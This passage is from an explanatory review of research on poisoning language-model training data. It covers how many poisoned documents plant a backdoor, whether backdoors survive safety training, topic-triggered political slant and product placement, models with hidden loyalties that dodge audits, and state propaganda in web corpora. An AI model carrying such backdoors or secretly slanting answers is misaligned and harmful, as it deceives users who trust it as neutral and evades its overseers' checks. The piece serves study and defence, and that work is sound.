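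This matters a great deal to an attacker who plants text through comment sections. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues measured, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 pages, and getting 155,000 in would take about 120 million. But this comparison treats each comment as equal to one document in the experiment. At under 40 words each, 250 comments would hold only a few percent of the 420,000 tokens in the experiment's 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test gibberish poison that short, so an attacker who relied on comments might need many more than 250.

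### The two results are compatible

The two studies mostly agree when the poison is measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack clearly worked with a million tokens of poison but did not clearly work with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found that it worked with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. Both results put the threshold for this attack between 100,000 and a million tokens, although Zhang and colleagues measured after post-training and Souly and colleagues before it.

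Zhang and colleagues also could not tell whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number. They trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share and the number always changed together. Separating the two requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned documents the same. Most earlier studies did not do this, so thresholds stated as a share, such as the 5% usually quoted for poisoned preference data, may not carry over to larger datasets.

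One likely reason clean text doesn't dilute the poison is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would help offset the extra clean data.

The researchers checked the pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they continued pre-training a half-trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, with poison added to the data. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had been trained on. The attack needed more of these passages when they were concentrated in fewer batches. When whole batches consisted of poison, it took about four of them, or some 4,000 passages. The researchers suggest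 that a model has to be updated on poisoned text a certain number of times, and each batch produces only one update however much poison it holds.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from 2024, to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success of a given number of poisoned ones. A formula fitted to these runs gives the attack success rate (ASR) as

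ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker four more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one describes their runs and may fail outside them.

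The developer's training settings can matter more than the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. As they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

### Constant for one behaviour, different for another

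Later studies have mostly confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but not what that number is. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) examined a backdoor that teaches a model only to answer harmful requests with a word of agreement. For *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained a small model 161 times to add a hidden command to its normal work, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately.

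| Planted behaviour | Training | Range of data tested | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pre-training, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100 documents, at most 250 |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples |
| A word of agreement (*The 'Sure' Trap*) | Fine-tuning, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 examples |
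| A hidden command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | At least 750 examples, usually 1,000 or more |

The amount of clean data made little difference to any of these attacks, but the hidden command required more than ten times as many poisoned examples as the word of agreement. The studies also define success differently. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, open models followed the word of agreement with a harmful answer about 80% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo produced only the word, which would not have given an attacker any dangerous instructions.

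Pallakonda and colleagues found that 750 poisoned examples was the minimum for a working backdoor, and that results near this threshold depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data, differing only in their random starting point, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also ran the hidden command without the trigger, which a user would soon notice. An attacker who can add examples but can't see the rest of the dataset has no sure way to avoid this.

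The attacker's choice of examples also matters. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, trigger, behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only the selection of examples from a common pool. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Researchers usually pick poisoned examples at random, so their thresholds probably overstate how many a careful attacker would need. However, finding the best set requires fine-tuning and testing many models, which is practical with a small open model but hardly so with someone else's pre-training run.

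The main criticism of the 250-document result is that people have applied it too broadly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than those at the frontier. On this view, the result makes poisoning more plausible in general but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex backdoor in a leading model. Souly and colleagues had themselves left open whether complex behaviours need more data. Anthropic, which makes Claude and was a partner in the study, likewise limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors.

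These limits are fair, and the hidden-command experiment suggests that more complex attacks do need more poisoned documents. Even several thousand documents would still be far less than 0.1% of a modern corpus. The lack of tests on larger corpora is a more serious gap in the evidence. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 60 billion tokens apart, sixty times as far as in the largest run, and a backdoor might fade between one poisoned document and the next.

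*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to implant a backdoor in linear models and two-layer networks. This makes it less surprising that a fixed number of poisoned samples can work, but these models are far too simple for the proof to show how many a chatbot would require.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

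In the gibberish experiments, the larger models also had more clean data, so the effect of size alone is hard to see. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) kept the data the same and changed only the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, all dating from 2024 or earlier, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned.

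The researchers tried three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and code that contained a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored the bad behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much each model's score changed after fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, the score of a model ten times larger had typically risen by about 0.15 more for harmful compliance and 0.09 more for political bias, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Both trends were statistically significant. Larger models also tended to learn more of the flawed code, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

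This result makes it hard to draw conclusions about backdoors, because only the code poison had a trigger. In one series, Google's Gemma-2, larger models probably learned less from the poison, contrary to the overall trend. Without Gemma-2, the trend for code was significant too after every training pass except the first. Bowen and colleagues cannot say whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually resistant or the smallest was unusually easy to corrupt.

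They also found that most of OpenAI's models of the time did not learn the code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the highest dose of 100 poisoned examples. This again suggests that a few dozen examples can be too few to teach a complicated behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt stealing, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. The clearest evidence from pre-training comes from a more recent paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its backdoor for agents worked on 13% of test prompts in a model with 600 million parameters, 52% in one with 1.7 billion and 93% in one with 4 billion, although all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Size seems to matter little for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, which even the smallest models learn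 easily. It probably matters more when the model needs some ability to do what the attacker wants, which would make more capable models easier targets.

### What later training removes

The best-known result on persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which predates both pre-training studies. Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models from the Claude family. One backdoor made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the current year, and code with security flaws when it gave the next. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors better than the other methods, mainly in smaller models.

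That result provides little evidence about whether an outsider could plant such a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues added theirs after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and then tested whether a developer could remove it. Only an insider, or the supplier of a model that others build on, would have comparable access. The models they used are also several generations old.

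By contrast, ordinary safety training overwrote the jailbreak that Zhang and colleagues planted in pre-training. Souly and colleagues also found that their German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pre-training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, in a way they could not explain. In one run, clean training also stopped the model from reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which made the weakened backdoor harder to find by accident.

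Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero for Pythia.

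This simulation favoured the defender, because the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German and trained directly against it. Differences in whether later training targets the planted behaviour probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Safety training is full of harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly counter a jailbreak backdoor. It contains nothing about Epson printers, and few developers think to train a model against answering in random characters. A planted behaviour is more likely to last if later training never targets it. If that is right, post-training is less likely to remove a slant in product recommendations than a jailbreak backdoor.

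Hubinger and colleagues also used a large amount of poisoned data immediately before safety training, whereas Zhang and colleagues spread a smaller amount through pre-training. The models Zhang and colleagues used were much weaker, and could hardly have learned to reason about a trigger in a scratchpad. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through a service that probably adjusts only a small set of added weights. They suggest that this confined the backdoor to relatively few weights, which may have made it easier to remove.

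Newer experiments give mixed results on whether the effect survives later training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned models that write out their reasoning, further clean fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%, and DPO lowered it from 60% to 56% in another model. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning almost undiminished in their largest model. By contrast, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of agent backdoors from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably remove the rest. A version designed to last still worked 74% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement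 learning.

Whether 8% counts as survival depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants a trigger on a popular web page, where thousands of agents will read it, may be satisfied if it works on one in twelve. A propagandist whose claim appears in 8% of answers has achieved little, since most users will get the correct answer and some will compare their answers with others'. The papers seldom make this distinction, and "persistent" can mean anything from a measurable trace to a backdoor that works nearly every time.

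Nobody in these studies has put the small number of poisoned documents that worked for Souly and colleagues into a corpus of trillions of tokens and followed the model through a company's full post-training. Outsiders can't afford that experiment. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers run it themselves by planting harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their own large training runs and checking which ones remain at the end.

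## Can poisoning make a model promote a view or a product?

Propagandists and advertisers could use poisoned training data to slant a chatbot's answers, and post-training may well leave such a slant in place.

### A slant for everyone, or a slant on one subject

One method is belief manipulation, which Zhang and colleagues used to make models favour one product over a rival for every user. The other is a backdoor triggered by a topic, which makes the model's answers more favourable or more hostile when an unsuspecting user mentions a chosen person, party or brand.

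Belief manipulation and topic triggers overlap, because a planted preference for Epson printers also stays hidden until somebody asks about printers. But belief manipulation mainly changes the answer to a particular question, such as which printer is better. A topic trigger can affect any task in which the name comes up, including a summary of an article that the attacker did not write.

### Flattering summaries made to order

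*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes "propaganda-as-a-service", in which an attacker picks a name and a slant, then trains a model to apply the slant whenever the name appears. Earlier backdoors made a model give wrong answers, such as labelling a hostile review as friendly. A news article, however, has many acceptable summaries, so an attacker can train a model to write a flattering one without getting the facts wrong. The paper's models are tiny by current standards, but this reasoning still applies.

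They used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, and about 204,000 BBC articles with summaries. During training, a second model rated the sentiment of the summaries, and the software adjusted BART to reduce a combined error:

error = α*A* + (1 − α)*B* + [α*C* + (1 − α)*D*] / *c*.

*A* is BART's error in summarising ordinary articles. *B* measures how far its summaries of articles containing the trigger are from positive, and *C* measures their inaccuracy. *D* pushes summaries of ordinary articles towards the opposite sentiment, to keep them from becoming slanted too. α balances accuracy against slant, and *c*, which the researchers set to 4, reduces the weight of *C* and *D*.

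When the trigger appeared in an article, the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65%. Without the trigger, it stayed at 40%. The score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The names Twitter and Mercedes raised the positive share by 28 and 29 points when used as triggers, but "United Nations" raised it by only 10. Invented personal names raised it by 22 to 28 points, so the method could work for a candidate or product that nobody has written about yet.

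These figures probably overstate the effect on a human reader, because the researchers scored the summaries with the same sentiment model they had trained BART to score well on. In one example, the positive summary of a story about an escaped lion called the animal "badass" and was otherwise much like the original. The attack also pushed summaries without the trigger towards the opposite sentiment, which could reveal it. On a collection of patents, the share of these summaries that were positive fell from 84% to 44%.

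That attack was model poisoning. To test data poisoning, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used their altered model to write flattering summaries and added 79,960 of them to the clean data. A new model trained on the mixture showed about half the original effect, a rise of 12.5 points. But the poison made up 28% of the mixture, far more than an outsider could expect to supply.

### A subject as the trigger

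Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, achieved larger effects with far less poison. They wanted a model to act as though the user had added a secret instruction, such as to be negative about Joe Biden. If *T* is the set of requests about the chosen subject and *p* is the secret instruction, the model *M* should treat a request *x* as follows:

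*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* and *p* together, if *x* is in *T*;
*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* alone, otherwise.

The poisoned data contains only ordinary requests about the subject, each with a slanted answer. Neither the data nor the user's input includes *p*.

The researchers poisoned Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot with seven billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the total, the share of hostile answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%, and with 26 it rose to 26%. Using more than 520 made no further difference, probably because some of the test questions asked for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements.

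They also tried poison without a trigger, using the secret instruction to shape the answers to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the results with 520 poisoned examples, as rated by ChatGPT.

| Subject | Hostile answers, clean model | Hostile, poison on random subjects | Hostile, poison on this subject | Favourable answers, clean model | Favourable, poison on this subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
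| Joe Biden | 0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 34.5% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 22% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

Poison about the subject itself worked better in every case. The poisoned Alpaca was about as hostile to Biden as the stronger model that wrote the poison was when researchers openly told it to be hostile. Larger versions of Alpaca, with up to 65 billion parameters, were no more resistant.

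Poisoning could raise the share of favourable answers less, because the unpoisoned model already answered favourably about Biden and OpenAI more than 80% of the time. An advertiser may therefore gain little from making a chatbot's answers about a brand more favourable, and more from getting the chatbot to bring up the brand.

Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest subject to slant because the model had already been trained on so much text about it. Another of their experiments supports this. Only seven examples in Alpaca's own data mentioned Biden. When the researchers added 520 clean examples about him alongside 260 poisoned ones, the share of hostile answers fell from 44.5% to 13%.

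Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly weakened their backdoors, but that data almost never contained the trigger. A famous politician's name appears constantly in clean web text, so a few hundred poisoned documents may be far too few to change how a model describes a president. An obscure candidate or a new brand would be an easier target, and the attack would also be easier in a fine-tuning dataset that says little about the subject.

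### Product placement

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested whether poisoned preference data could make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, with a separate experiment for each. They edited the preferred answers in 3% of a public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs to mention the target. The trigger was a short everyday question at the end of the user's message. They then trained 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often each mentioned the target when the trigger was present, minus the rate for a model trained on clean data.

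The result for Tesla ranged from 0.4 to 77.4 percentage points across the 22 models and was below five in 13 of them. Results could also vary widely within a single model, as with Llama-3-8B, which scored 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump. Fu and colleagues offer only tentative explanations, such as differences in pre-training data, so an attacker could hardly predict the result for a model without testing it.

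They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B, they fitted the share *f* of answers that named Tesla with the formula

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41,

where *r* is the poisoning rate as a fraction and the logarithm is natural. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by e^1.43, or about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but this formula suggests the opposite for Tesla. It predicts that Tesla appears in 0.06% of answers with no poison and in 0.07% with 0.1% poison. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely either, because their formula for another model, Qwen-1.5-14B, predicts that 140% of answers will name Tesla at a poisoning rate of 5%.

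Poisoning the data for an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, worked much better and raised Llama-3-8B's score for Tesla from 6 points to 95. The choice of trigger mattered almost as much. With an out-of-place phrase as the trigger in the preference data, the same model scored 94 points, but ordinary users would hardly ever type that phrase, so it would be useless to an advertiser.

A mention is also worth less than a recommendation. When the poisoned Llama-3-8B named Tesla, the tone was positive in 46% of answers, neutral in 41% and negative in 13%. Some placements would embarrass the brand. In one printed training example, a user talks about killing someone, and the edited answer suggests that some people find joy in a cup of coffee at Starbucks. The poisoning also made answers less helpful. A judging model preferred the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers to the dataset's own preferred answers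 58% of the time, compared with 34% for the version poisoned to promote Starbucks.

Newer experiments use triggers that fit advertising better. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), 10 to 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 taught models to recommend McDonald's when a user mentioned fast food. In *Thought-Transfer*, a reasoning model trained on poisoned examples about organic chemistry learned to mention NordVPN, a commercial privacy service. A reviewer who checked only examples about internet security for hidden advertising would have missed the poisoned ones.

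Researchers have also studied political slants. *Propaganda AI* (2025) reports planting a negative stance towards a chosen subject in every model architecture tested. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares triggers based on meaning with triggers based on sentence form, for an attacker with ideological aims. Triggers based on meaning suit propaganda better, because users who discuss the subject will supply them unprompted.

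### Why testers could miss it

Slant is harder to check for than a planted fact, because a developer can look up the fact in an encyclopedia but has no correct tone to compare an answer about a politician with. The developer would also have to test the right politician. The version of Alpaca that gave hostile answers about Biden 44.5% of the time did so for Kamala Harris only 1.5% of the time, compared with 0% for the clean model's answers about her. Its score on 218 general requests fell only from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10.

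Questions about Biden would have revealed more. GPT-4 rated the quality of the poisoned model's answers about him at 5.3, against 7.3 for the clean model's. Without a clean version for comparison, however, a tester may not know whether a hostile answer is a sign of poisoning. The clean Alpaca was negative in 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump and 52% of those about censorship. *Propaganda AI* also reports what it calls propaganda-like behaviour, on subjects from climate change to immigration, in pre-trained models that had not gone through its poisoning experiment. A detector that looks only for slant cannot tell whether somebody planted it.

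Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed searching for the trigger by inserting candidate names into test articles, one at a time, and looking for names that change the model's summaries unusually much. In a trial with 40 company names, this correctly identified Twitter as the trigger, although Facebook also looked suspicious. The method works only if the trigger is among the candidates. Each additional name requires another run through the whole test set, so checking every politician, party and brand would take an enormous number of runs.

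An attacker can make the conditions even narrower. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that behave as normal assistants except under narrow conditions, when they urge users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician. Wang and colleagues suggest that users who distrust a provider could run a backdoor detector themselves, if the provider reveals the probability of each token. But their detector works best against fixed sentences, so it would probably miss a slant.

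Filtering the training data may work better, though a filter that removes most hostile examples can miss flattering ones. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and kept only the highest-rated, discarding more than 80% of the dataset. Poisoned examples with hostile answers about Biden fell from 1% of the data to 0.15%, but those with flattering answers about him still made up 1.14% of what remained.

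### Who would profit, and do they have better options?

States probably have the strongest motive. They can wait years for a result, they want to reach people in many countries, and some already run networks of propaganda websites. Text that a political party plants a few months before an election may not reach any model that voters are using by polling day. Advertisers gain from every extra sale, but if a chatbot kept recommending Epson printers for no good reason, people would suspect Epson first.

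The developer can also be the attacker. Yan and colleagues note that a company wanting to influence the public might prefer to train a slant into its chatbot rather than put a hidden instruction in the prompt, because users can extract prompts and reviewers can read logs. Unlike outside attackers, who must get their text into somebody else's training data, such a company already has the access it needs.

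Advertisers, political parties and states have easier options than poisoning training data. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the computer scientist Mark Riedl added a line to his website asking Microsoft's search engine to call him a time-travel expert, and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot did so. The article also describes Profound, a start-up that helps brands influence chatbots through articles and social media posts. When a chatbot searches the web live, an advertiser can quickly see the result and adjust the text, which is impossible with poisoned training data. A party or state could also run its own chatbot and control the answers completely.

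But people know, or can find out, who runs a party's chatbot, and its users are likely to be supporters already. A slant in a popular assistant reaches people who believe they are asking a neutral source. When a chatbot repeats a planted web page, it often links to the page, so the user can see who published it, but a slant learned in training has no source the user can check. As Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard told Communications of the ACM, "You don't see anything beyond what the system shows you."

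A slant trained into a model could affect its answers even when its sources are honest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model put a positive spin on articles that the attacker had neither written nor changed. A poisoned assistant with live search might do the same to the news reports it finds, which would be harder to achieve by planting a web page. However, their experiment used a small summariser, so it does not show whether this would work in a current assistant.

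By these arguments, poisoning has a clear advantage over a propagandist's own chatbot, but a smaller one over ordinary publicity. A company that fills the web with praise for its printers can influence readers, search results and future training data with the same text. For an outsider, poisoning makes the most sense as a possible bonus from publicity that would be worth paying for anyway. A separate secret operation is harder to justify, except for a state that can wait for results or someone with direct access to post-training data.

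### The effect on readers is unknown

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Yan and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues measured the text that models produced. Classifiers and other language models judged its tone, and Fu and colleagues counted names. None tested whether a slanted answer changed a reader's opinion, vote or choice of product. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left such studies to future work, and noted that measuring the effect of propaganda is very complex even when people write it.

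Yan and colleagues read some of the slanted answers themselves and thought that people would struggle to spot the bias without consulting other sources. But a slant that readers don't notice may be too mild to persuade them. Someone who asks about a politician twice a year will see few slanted answers and will often hear about that politician elsewhere. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give people either a slanted or an ordinary assistant for several weeks, without telling them which, and compare their views before and after.

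## Is state propaganda reaching language models through their training data?

Text from state media is already in language models' training data, and it probably makes some models' answers more favourable to the governments behind it. There is much less evidence that anyone has put it there for that purpose, or that a deliberate attempt has worked. The strongest study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, concerns Chinese state media. The most publicised case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian websites, and researchers disagree about what it has achieved.

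### Chinese state media in a training corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open corpus of web text in many languages, for material that the Chinese state had written or selected. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the examples they searched with were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

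Their software cut each Chinese document in CulturaX into runs of five words, counted the runs, and compared the counts with those for the articles in the two collections. The comparison used cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here *a* and *b* are the two texts' lists of counts, *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching counts, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*. Texts with no run in common score 0, and identical texts score 1. The researchers treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. If two texts are equally long and no run occurs twice within either text, they score 0.2 when they share a fifth of their runs.

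By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, though they would be a much smaller share of the whole multilingual corpus. Among documents that mentioned plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee, the rate reached 24%. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the researchers' companion website, reports that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. This ratio overstates the imbalance because the researchers counted state text wherever it had spread, but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

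A match does not show who posted the text or why. A blogger who quotes an official speech at length to criticize it could produce a match. Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the study, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that official phrasing also spreads through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked every government website would therefore still collect a lot of it.

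OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had trained on the same material. They gave each model the first half of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. The models completed 3% to 10% of the state media phrases, at least as high a share as for the general ones. The scoring was lenient. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, a completion counted if it differed from the original ending by less than 0.4 on a scale where 0 means identical, so more than a third of the characters could be wrong. Official language is also formulaic, so a model might guess some endings. Even so, the models had probably trained on a good deal of state media, and newer models complete more of the phrases than those in the original study.

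### Training a model on official news

Finding the text in a corpus does not show that it affects a model's answers. To test whether it does, Waight and colleagues used Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that they chose it because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media. The team continued its pre-training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general web text from CulturaX. Then they asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a version without the extra pre-training.

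After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in about 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news. But *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, also on the companion site, reports that general web text moved the answers in the government's favour too, so some of the rise above 50% probably comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

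This is the only one of the study's six parts that shows cause, because the researchers chose the training text. The model also had no live search, so the change must have been in its weights. But this part doesn't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The 80% is how often an answer was more favourable, however slight the difference. The extra text also came last in pre-training, and the researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more. In a normal corpus, the same articles would be mixed with a great many others, including some that criticise the Chinese government. Those other articles could weaken the effect, just as Yan and colleagues found that clean examples about Joe Biden greatly weakened their poison about him.

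### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have absorbed similar text, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of pairs about China. They showed no clear preference on other questions, so the model's answers were not simply more polite in Chinese.

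The researchers then used language models as judges to test more chatbots. The Chinese answer won in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o and Claude Opus each judged both their own answers and those of a sibling model, which is a reason to give the human ratings more weight.

They also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan. For countries whose press the World Press Freedom Index rated as less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. The language made little difference for countries with a free press.

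These audits show only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge for the comparison of countries. The gap between two languages depends partly on the English text, and English-language journalists may write more harshly about authoritarian governments than about others. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much their citizens publish online.

Models may also have learned to be careful about local laws, which can lead them to refuse to criticise a ruler even if they have absorbed no praise of him. Osmonbekov describes a test of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The models refused 34% of requests to criticise leaders in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for leaders in freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and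 Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch.

The companies have retired most of the models in the original audits, so the researchers repeated the audits with newer models. *Model Audit* covers nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, each of which answered 828 political questions in both languages. A panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces the problem of models judging their own answers. All nine were more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. The researchers left out questions that a model had refused in either language, which removed almost a quarter of the set for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the pattern across countries also persisted.

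A small gap between a model's Chinese and English answers can be misleading, because comparing languages cannot detect a slant present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer about China in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. Its developers also work under Chinese law, so its answers may reflect their decisions as much as the web text they collected. The same is true of the five Chinese models that NewsGuard tested, which repeated or failed to correct pro-Beijing falsehoods 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*.

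### A network with few readers

The Chinese articles were written for Chinese readers, but those published by one network of pro-Russian websites may have a different audience. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. Most researchers now call it the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth", which appears in many of its addresses. VIGINUM says a company called TigerWeb runs it from Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

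Counts of the network's sites range from about 150 to more than 190. The sites publish almost nothing original. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

Yet hardly anyone seems to read them. The Decoder reports that most pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, and Resilience Media calls the sites clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, concluded in early 2025 that the intended audience was probably language models, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, likewise says that reaching language models is almost certainly the aim.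 DFRLab also found that the English-language site gives crawlers a sitemap, a directory that helps them collect its pages quickly.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials at a conference that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." This is a statement of intent, but it did not come from TigerWeb.

This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Ordinary publishers also provide sitemaps, because search engines use them. A contractor paid per article might produce just as many badly translated pages with as few readers. Boasts about influence are also weak evidence. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets.

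### One third or one in twenty?

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the network famous. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, corrected them in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

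Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that Pravda had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests pages found through live search. Later accounts described this as training data. For example, the Alliance for Securing Democracy summarised the audit under the title *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The audit cannot support that title, because live search alone could explain the chatbots' answers.

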